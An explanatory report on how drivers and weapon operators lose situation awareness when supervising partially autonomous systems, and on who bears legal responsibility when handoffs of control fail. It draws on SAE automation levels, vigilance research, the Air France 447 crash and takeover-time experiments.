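# Operator Responsibility and the Handoff Problem in Partially Autonomous Vehicles and Weapons

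## Levels of automation, situation awareness and kinds of liability

A partially autonomous machine does most of a task itself and relies on a person to supervise it, approve what it does, or take over when it reaches its limits. Cars that steer themselves on motorways work this way, as do many air-defence batteries and armed drones. A handoff is the transfer of control from the machine to the person, whether or not the machine requests it. Handoffs are difficult because the person has often had little to do and stopped following events. The law may still hold that person responsible for what happens next.

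Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads a book, as the car's design allows. Roadworks, which the car cannot handle, close the lane 300 metres ahead. A chime and a dashboard message alert the person to take the wheel. This signal is a takeover request (UN and UK rules call it a transition demand). The car covers about 30 metres every second, so the person has roughly ten seconds, called the time budget, to put the book down, look up, work out what is wrong and steer. The takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake.

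When a partially autonomous car hands control back to a driver who has been reading, the first question is whether the driver can take over in time. If not, the second is whether the driver, the company that built the car, or the state that allowed it on the road is responsible for the crash. Weapons raise the same two questions, except that the person may be an operator with a few seconds to stop a launch, and the state usually owns the weapon.

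### The SAE levels

Engineers and legislators mostly describe automated cars with a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. Driving here means the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is whoever must act when the system fails or leaves the conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in fair weather.

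| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | Set conditions |
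| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

Automatic emergency braking is only Level 0, because it intervenes briefly and then leaves the driving to the driver. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car. As SAE International points out, one vehicle might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. After a crash, an investigator therefore needs to know which feature was running, not just which features the car has.

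The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for handoffs. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, offers a single test for it: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The two levels can look identical to a passenger, because in both the car keeps its lane and its distance without anyone touching the pedals. But a Level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver has to catch the rest and take over at once when something goes wrong, with no guarantee of a warning. A Level 3 system does all the monitoring within its set conditions, detects when it is about to leave them, and issues a takeover request.

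Under the test in *Driving Automation Definitions*, someone reading a book in a Level 3 car is not driving until the takeover chime sounds. SAE International calls this person a fallback-ready user, and UK law has a similar figure, the user-in-charge. Such a person need not monitor the car but must stay receptive to it, in the way people notice a fire alarm without listening for one. The duty extends a little beyond responding to the chime, so some Level 3 handoffs come without a request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and act, whether or not a takeover request follows. The user is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror.

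How long the user gets to take over is less clear. Under SAE International's standard, a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request and makes the request early enough for an appropriate response, but the standard gives no exact figure. It also could not enforce one, because it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. The time people need has to be measured by experiment, and the results vary a good deal. If the user never responds, a Level 3 car may be able to stop itself safely in some places, such as beside a clear hard shoulder, but the definition does not require this everywhere. The Level 4 definition does, which is why a passenger may sleep at Level 4 but not at Level 3.

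These are the roles designers intended, and people do not always fill them. A Level 2 driver absorbed in a phone is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, though plainly not receptive. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its design intent, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype intended for Level 4 keeps that label even while a test driver supervises it on public roads, so the test driver can be the main safeguard even though the label implies that the car does not need one. The level indicates who is responsible for watching or taking over, but it is poor evidence that the person could have done so. SAE International also warns that "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law.

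### In, on and out of the loop

People describe a weapon's autonomy by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. No numbered scale for weapons is in general use. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, gives widely quoted definitions of the terms. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

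The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene to end an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that in-the-loop roughly matches semi-autonomous and on-the-loop comes closest to operator-supervised, but stresses that people use all these terms loosely. The American definitions may change, since President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

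An operator in the loop might only approve a target that the software has found and identified. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot, provided that the operator selects the target. The operator may select a single target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general category, such as a model of tank.

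For operator-supervised weapons, the directive requires that the operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a time limit but, like the several seconds at Level 3, gives no exact figure. Human Rights Watch applies a stricter standard and counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

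In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop using terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" altogether, partly because which term applies depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the loop is all of driving, but on it if the loop is only the control of speed and distance. The terms also set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. DiNapoli would replace them with meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and influence over a system to answer for what it does.

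The objection is a good one, but the terms are still useful for describing what a person is supposed to do in a particular use of a particular machine. According to Just Security, the drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which is a human in the loop. As with cars, a person can have different roles when using the same hardware.

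A Level 2 driver is roughly on the loop for steering and speed. A Level 3 user is harder to classify, because they may stop watching until the car asks them to take over. The closest equivalent in the American directive is a rule for weapons that cannot complete an engagement within the limits their commander and operator intended. Such a weapon must break off or get further input from the operator, much as a car must stop if its driver does not take over. Either kind of stop can be dangerous. A stationary car in a live lane is a hazard, and an air-defence system that ceases fire may leave the people it protects exposed.

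"Out of the loop" has a second meaning, from psychology, which describes a person who has stopped following what an automated system is doing. An operator who must approve every shot is in the loop by design, but can be out of it in this second sense after three quiet hours at a screen.

### Situation awareness

Such a person has lost situation awareness. In the standard account, published in 1995, the American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which are unrelated to the SAE levels. The first is perception of the relevant things in one's surroundings. The second is comprehension of what they mean together, given one's goals. The third is projection of what they will do next.

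At the first level, the reader who looks up from the book sees cones, an arrow sign and a van in the mirror. An air-defence operator at the same level sees a new track on the radar display, with its height, speed and heading, and perhaps a transponder code.

At the second level of situation awareness, the driver understands that the lane is closing and that the van occupies the gap the car needs. The weapon operator works out that the track is climbing along a civil air route at an airliner's speed and is therefore probably an airliner.

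For the driver, projection means judging that the van will have passed in three seconds, leaving room to move over before the cones. For the operator, it means estimating where the aircraft will be in a minute, whether it will come within range of anything the battery protects, and how long the decision can wait.

A person can act before reaching the second level of situation awareness, let alone the third. A driver who seizes the wheel at the sound of the chime has a short takeover time but may still steer into the van. An operator can likewise press a button promptly without knowing what the track is. A record of when somebody touched the controls therefore only partly shows whether they had time to act.

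### Kinds of liability

If the handoff fails and somebody is hurt, several bodies of law may apply. They give different weight to what the person at the controls knew and how long they had to react.

Negligence is the usual ground for suing over an accident. The injured party must show that the defendant, whether a driver or a company, owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, and so caused the harm. The circumstances include how much warning the driver had, so a court expects less of a driver who had two seconds than of one who had ten. It can also consider why the driver was not watching.

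Product liability falls on those who make or sell a defective product. The defect may be in the manufacture of one item, in the design shared by every item, or in the instructions and warnings. In many places the claimant has to prove the defect and the resulting harm, but not carelessness. American courts, however, often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test. A takeover request that comes too late for ordinary people to respond to may be a design defect.

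Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party a percentage of the blame and divides the damages accordingly. If an injured driver has lost $1 million and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the driver and 40% on the manufacturer, the driver recovers $400,000. Many American states would award this driver nothing, because they bar recovery by claimants who bear more than half the fault. If the victim is a blameless pedestrian, the driver and manufacturer share the damages, and some jurisdictions let the pedestrian collect the full amount from either one.

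Criminal liability exists to punish, and it requires a much higher standard of proof than a civil claim. In common-law countries, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious offences require both a forbidden act or omission and a guilty state of mind, which may be intention, recklessness or, for some offences, gross negligence. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a risk, so what the defendant actually knew matters more than in a civil claim. Many lesser traffic offences require no guilty state of mind.

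In the law of armed conflict, command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish war crimes by subordinates under their effective control. It applies if the commander knew or should have known that the subordinates were committing war crimes or were about to. The doctrine presupposes that a human subordinate committed a crime, and a weapon picking the wrong target by itself does not meet that condition.

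State responsibility attaches to the country, not to any individual. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and the conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when a soldier exceeds orders. The state must then stop the breach and make reparation, whether or not an operator has been convicted. It can therefore owe reparation for an unlawful strike even where there is a responsibility gap, meaning that an autonomous system caused the harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

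## Why people watching an automated system lose awareness

Blaming an operator for a failed handoff is easier if they could have known what was happening when control returned to them. Often they could not, even with their eyes open and nothing to distract them. Psychologists began studying why in the 1940s because radar observers were missing submarines.

### Attention during long watches

British airborne radar observers in the Second World War flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as each watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

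Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, used a six-inch pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one for every hundred movements. Some participants watched for one or two hours, others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low, but the break restored it completely. A telephone message after an hour, urging participants to try harder, also sharply improved detection. Briefing them about a period when they would need to be especially alert made no difference.

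Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's results, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one of them, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. The signals a tired monitor misses could include the critical one.

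Researchers still dispute why people watching an automated system lose awareness. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. They may also stop looking, or keep looking while thinking about something else. A court might treat looking away as a choice, though attention can drift involuntarily.

The clock is an imperfect model of a car. Its pointer skipped 36 times an hour, while a Level 2 system may go for weeks without a serious error, and people detect rare signals less reliably than frequent ones. But a road offers more to look at than a blank dial. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal.

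### Watching without acting

Boredom only partly explains why people watching an automated system lose awareness. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The five conditions ranged from choosing a route unaided to leaving the choice entirely to the program. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. They could still report what was on the display, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been receiving answers instead of working them out. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

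Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, suggested why people watching an automated system lose awareness. Someone running a plant by hand keeps in mind predictions about what it will do next, along with half-made decisions, and these take time to build up. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over has no such preparation and acts on minimal information.

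*Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) describes a simulator study in which Merat and Jamson found something similar in drivers. Some of the forty participants drove at 40 mph, and others rode in automated mode. The automation dealt with some hazards itself and handed others to the driver with an audible warning. Drivers in the automated condition braked as soon as they heard the warning, but less effectively than those who had been driving throughout. Merat and Jamson attributed the difference to lost situation awareness. The drivers may also have expected the car to deal with the hazard, since it had dealt with others.

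### Trust, fading skills and mode confusion

Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, associate it with highly reliable systems. They give the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. Its flaps and slats were wrongly set. The crew relied on a warning system to alert them and did not check for themselves, but the system had failed.

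Trusting a machine more after every uneventful hour is partly reasonable, because a thousand checks that find nothing wrong are evidence that it is reliable. But a good record on clear motorways is poor evidence of how a car will handle its first roadworks.

Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A complacent driver does not look for cones ahead, while a driver with automation bias sees the cones but assumes the car has a reason for not slowing down. In a weapon system, the output might be a recommended target.

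Skills also fade without use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. The expert also cannot easily tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are making the process misbehave. Morgan and colleagues found more indirect support for skill loss in drivers. They report that automation lowers situation awareness, so people may gain less experience from the hours they spend in the car.

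Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. One possible explanation, listed in slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, is that the crew meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is about four times as steep at normal approach speeds. In a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features, a driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may start reading when they still need to watch the road.

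### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge combined several of these problems into a general argument about automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate and to watch the machine do the rest. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Instead, the operator has had less practice and the workload jumps.

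People also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it was installed because it decides faster and better than they do. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her case rests partly on Mackworth's work, which she cited for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. The 10% drop Mackworth found does not support a claim that strong. But people do miss some failures, which is all the argument requires.

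The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge suggested simulator practice or a short period of manual control in every shift. For failures that develop within seconds, however, she argued that the response should be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A handoff that gives the operator ten seconds to take over comes close to this category of failure.

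Later researchers have mostly agreed. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, judged the problems still unresolved after more than three decades in a 2017 paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*. The paper cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that training and procedures can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

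*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) argues that the more reliable an automated system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to take over successfully, a problem it calls the automation conundrum. But greater reliability can still reduce the total harm from handoffs by making them rarer. Suppose a car hands control to its driver 100 times a year, and the driver mishandles 5% of those handoffs, or five. Engineers then cut the number of handoffs to ten, and the driver, now out of practice, mishandles 20%, or two. Each handoff is four times as risky, but the number mishandled each year falls from five to two.

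The better total is a good reason to sell the second car, but it does little to justify blaming the driver, who was less prepared for each of those two failures than the first driver was for any of the five.

Not all the evidence supports the conundrum. In an experiment by Kaber and Endsley, 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, with ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. The students let the most boxes through when they worked by hand. Underload may also be less common than the argument assumes. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that found no significant fall in mental workload from manual to Level 2 driving. However, the same paper treats lower situation awareness and greater drowsiness as widely accepted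 effects of automation.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two qualified co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed displays became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The times below come from the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator.

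| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the co-pilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute and the stall warning stops |
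| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The co-pilot flying lowers the nose; the speed readings return and the stall warning restarts |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the basic remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilots were vigilant enough to notice the lost speed readings within seconds, but they did not understand the situation. The BEA found that nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning, which competed for attention with another alert that had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.

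Mode confusion probably contributed. When the speed readings failed, the flight computers switched from a mode that prevents stalls to one that does not. One co-pilot read the change out, but the BEA thought the other might not have understood what it meant and might have believed the aircraft could not stall. A guidance display also disappeared and came back in a different mode, which neither pilot called out. At times it showed commands to raise the nose. The BEA thought the co-pilot flying probably followed them, which would be an example of automation bias.

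The pilots also had little relevant practice. After initial training, a pilot is unlikely to experience the approach to a stall more than a few times in a career. The crew had practised for unreliable speed readings a few months earlier, but without the stream of fault messages they received over the Atlantic. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that their training met regulatory standards. It adds that Airbus and Air France already knew of deficiencies in the probes and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash, while the European regulator had decided not to require the change.

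The crew had more than four minutes, but the BEA judged that by about the two-minute mark, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered the aircraft. The stall warning made the situation harder to understand because it stopped when the speed readings became invalid, even though the stall was continuing. It returned when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm.

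The crash does not conclusively prove Bainbridge's argument, because faulty speed readings could have confused even a crew that had been flying by hand all night, and investigators had to infer what the pilots believed from their voices and control inputs. It does show that minutes of warning may not help people who cannot work out what is wrong.

### Drowsiness on long automated drives

Drivers have less training than airline pilots, and they may also be drowsy. Researchers use the term "passive fatigue" for drowsiness caused by having too little to do. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, cite earlier work in which it appeared after 15 minutes of automated driving. In their study, 40 people each spent 50 minutes in a Level 3 prototype on a closed track in Australia. Near the end, 25 had a two-minute conversation with a voice program that asked what they could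 see around them; the other 15 had none. Cockram and colleagues concluded that the conversation helped support vigilance. Being asked to rate their sleepiness during the drive may also have woken participants a little, and each had a safety driver alongside.

Some measured effects are small. Morgan and colleagues report a simulator study by Jamson and others in which drowsiness was 2% higher in automated than in manual driving.

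Recent work has not settled how attention changes over hours. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) tracked drivers' gaze in a simulator, but each automated stretch lasted only a few minutes, too short to show the effects of prolonged monitoring. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 20 minutes of monotonous simulated driving to encourage fatigue, then tested whether a puff of peppermint helped people take over. Technical problems left 33 usable trials from 18 people, too few to show whether it did. Participants also had to watch the road, so the results apply more closely to Level 2 than to Level 3.

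### Keeping the person engaged

Automation can also leave people with attention to spare. Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment by Young and Stanton in which drivers ranging from novice to expert drove for ten minutes at each of four levels of automation. As the car did more, drivers did better on an unrelated visual task, which suggests they had spare mental capacity. They also stayed steadier in their lane and kept a better distance from the car ahead, but the automation was doing much of the steering and spacing. Ten minutes is too short for much fatigue to develop, and a driver with spare capacity may use it to look at a phone instead of watching for hazards. That is one reason many cars now use cameras to check where the driver is looking.

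Giving people something relevant to do seems to help. Cockram and colleagues describe a simulator study by Mahajan and others in which a voice assistant spoke every three minutes during a 30-minute Level 3 drive. It gave hazard alerts and mock reminders and made general conversation. Participants with the assistant were less sleepy and had no microsleeps, and in a follow-up they were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully.

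The division of work between person and computer matters too. In Kaber and Endsley's box task, students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also proposed strategies, possibly because weighing its suggestions added to their workload. A Level 2 car similarly helps with execution, but the driver has very little to plan on an empty motorway.

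## How long a driver takes to regain control and awareness

A driver who has been reading or watching a film needs time after a takeover request to understand what is happening and take control. Researchers have reported times from under a second to 40 seconds. Much of the variation arises because they stop timing at different points.

### From the request to stable driving

The driver in the earlier example is reading a book at 110 km/h when the car chimes for the roadworks ahead. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, put the book down, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Meanwhile, they look for the reason for the chime and decide whether to brake or change lanes. Then they make a first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The car may still wander in its lane for a while before the driver is controlling it smoothly.

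*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four moments that researchers commonly time: when the driver's gaze first moves, when their eyes reach the road, when their hands reach the wheel, and when they intervene. In a separate experiment, Zhang and others found that drivers took longer to move their arms from a task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over, especially when their arms had far to travel.

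An international standard defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands on the wheel. Others measure until the driver makes a conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the conscious input because getting the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about the same time across situations.

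Suppose a chime gives a driver ten seconds to take over. The driver touches the wheel after 1.8 seconds, turns it at 3.5 seconds, understands which lane is closing at 7 seconds and has the car steady at 25. A researcher could report any of these as the takeover time. A court that saw only the steering data might conclude that the driver had control for 6.5 of the ten seconds, although the driver had understood the situation for only three.

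### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used driving simulators, and five used real cars. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Participants faced very different situations in the experiments near the two ends of that range. In one, they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the other, which had the longest average, the car gave a 60-second countdown, so they did not need to hurry.

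Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies, in which mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Takeover time therefore reflects how quickly drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they touch the controls.

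An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to make takeover times vary more. A participant who never responds has no takeover time, so researchers leave such people out and their averages come out too low. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

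In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers with no emergency. They tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without another task to do. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. People with another task were slower, and their times varied more.

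The slowest driver, who took 25.7 seconds to regain control, might have been much faster if something had been in the way. But a driver who hears a chime on an open road may not know whether it is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average one.

### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model to separate the influences on takeover time. In their baseline case, a car at Level 3 or above makes an audible takeover request in an urgent situation, while the driver is looking at something they are not holding and no other road users are in the way. The model estimates a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for this case. The table shows the estimate when only one condition changes.

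| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 seconds |
| Request includes vibration as well as sound | 1.80 seconds |
| No visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Driver must allow for other road users | 2.58 seconds |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 seconds |
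| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time, which fits the idea that drivers use the time they have. In the model, holding a device adds about half a second. Direct comparisons within individual experiments show a larger delay of 1.33 seconds. Tasks that involve only listening or thinking had no significant effect on the mean takeover time, although they could still affect how well a person drives afterwards.

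People also get faster with practice, taking over about a second sooner the second time in an experiment than the first. Most of the 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so many of their averages include practised responses. The owner of a reliable car may go months between takeover requests, so their response would be more like a participant's on the first trial.

In one experiment covered by Liang and colleagues' review, Körber and others gave younger and older drivers an audible request to take over in an urgent situation. With nothing else to do, younger drivers took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers averaged 2.41 and 3.41 seconds, so heavy traffic added about a second for both groups and age made little difference. A phone conversation changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds, and in one group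 it shortened them.

Li and others did find an effect of age. In their less urgent experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect across studies. They suggest that older drivers may react more slowly but also be more cautious, and so take over as soon as they can even when they could wait.

The type of hazard can affect a takeover more than a distraction does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over for a pedestrian or for a crash on the road ahead. Each participant faced both hazards under three conditions: with no other task, during a conversation, and during a memory task. Takeovers for the pedestrian took longer and varied more than those for the crash, while the extra tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car.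 Neither task took drivers' eyes off the road, so the result does not show that reading or using a phone is harmless.

It is unclear how well simulator results apply to real roads. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. Drivers may respond faster on a real road because a crash could hurt someone. But the drivers in the study were probably the manufacturers' test staff, who are paid to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how fast an ordinary owner would respond after watching a film for half an hour.

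### The UK simulator study

Most of this research uses artificial tasks or only one or two everyday ones. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) compared six activities that people might do in a self-driving car. The research agency Lacuna ran the study with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, using a simulator at each university. They recruited 96 or 97 people (the report gives both figures) and analysed data from 87 of them, 63 at UCL and 24 at Loughborough.

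Each person took eight automated motorway drives of two to four minutes. On six, they watched a film on a phone in a dashboard cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a word search or sudoku, drank water, or pretended to eat popcorn by moving cotton balls into a cup on their chest. On the other two they did nothing. Each drive ended with a beep and a message on the display. In some drives the car was approaching roadworks at 68 mph, and the driver would have to slow down. In others it was moving at 37 mph in congestion that then cleared, so the driver would have to speed up.

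The researchers told people to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and gave them up to 30 seconds. They did not mention that UN rules for such cars allow about ten seconds. At UCL, timing stopped when the driver used the wheel or pedals. At Loughborough, it stopped when the driver said "Ready to drive", and a researcher then gave them control.

The table shows the mean takeover times, along with the share of people who had completely stopped the activity and put it away.

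| Activity | UCL: mean time | UCL: fully stopped | Loughborough: mean time | Loughborough: fully stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film on cradled phone | 4.28 s | 15.5% | 4.57 s | 43.5% |
| Tetris on handheld phone | 4.58 s | 12.1% | 5.25 s | 82.6% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s | 90.3% | 4.50 s | 95.7% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 s | 79.7% | 4.67 s | 83.3% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 88.1% | 3.87 s | 87.5% |
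| Pretend popcorn | 4.02 s | 81.4% | 4.59 s | 79.2% |
| Nothing, congestion | 3.08 s | n/a | 3.24 s | n/a |
| Nothing, roadworks | 3.12 s | n/a | 3.58 s | n/a |

These averages are well under ten seconds, but some people at both sites took longer. The fastest takeover took 0.70 seconds, after drinking water, and the slowest took 24.4 seconds, after reading a magazine. A car at 68 mph travels about 740 metres in that time. Some of the delay came from people tidying up first, such as those at UCL who put the lids back on their pens before they took the wheel.

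Many people started driving before they had finished with their phones. Some gave up trying to pause the film and took over with it still playing. Others put the handheld phone on the passenger seat, but the Tetris music kept playing, and they kept glancing back or reaching over to turn it off. The Department for Transport argues that people took over faster because they had not stopped what they were doing. That may be true of some people, but the average takeover time was longest with the handheld phone at both sites.

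The gap between 12.1% and 82.6% for Tetris is too large for the phone alone to explain. Saying "Ready to drive" may have prompted people at Loughborough to put things away first, whereas people at UCL only had to touch the wheel. If so, a car could ask drivers to confirm that they are ready, though this would take some of the time available.

Cameras tracked where people looked from the request to take control until they had driven manually for 30 seconds. They spent more than 20 seconds looking at the road and under two at the speedometer. They looked at the rear-view mirror for an average of a quarter of a second, and at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Five people did not look at a mirror in any of their drives. People also glanced at the car's display, apparently for an explanation, but it showed only an instruction to take control.

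The missing mirror checks are worrying, though neither situation required a change of lane. The researchers did not record how each person drove without automation, so they could not tell whether the same drivers would have skipped the checks anyway. The study found no significant effect of the activities on how often drivers strayed from their lane.

Several features of the study probably made people take back control faster than they would in ordinary use. The automated drives were short, and after the first few trials everyone knew a request to take over was coming. The researchers excluded people who wear glasses, some of whom would have to swap reading glasses for driving ones. Some participants also seem to have thought they should watch the road, and those reading magazines often looked up.

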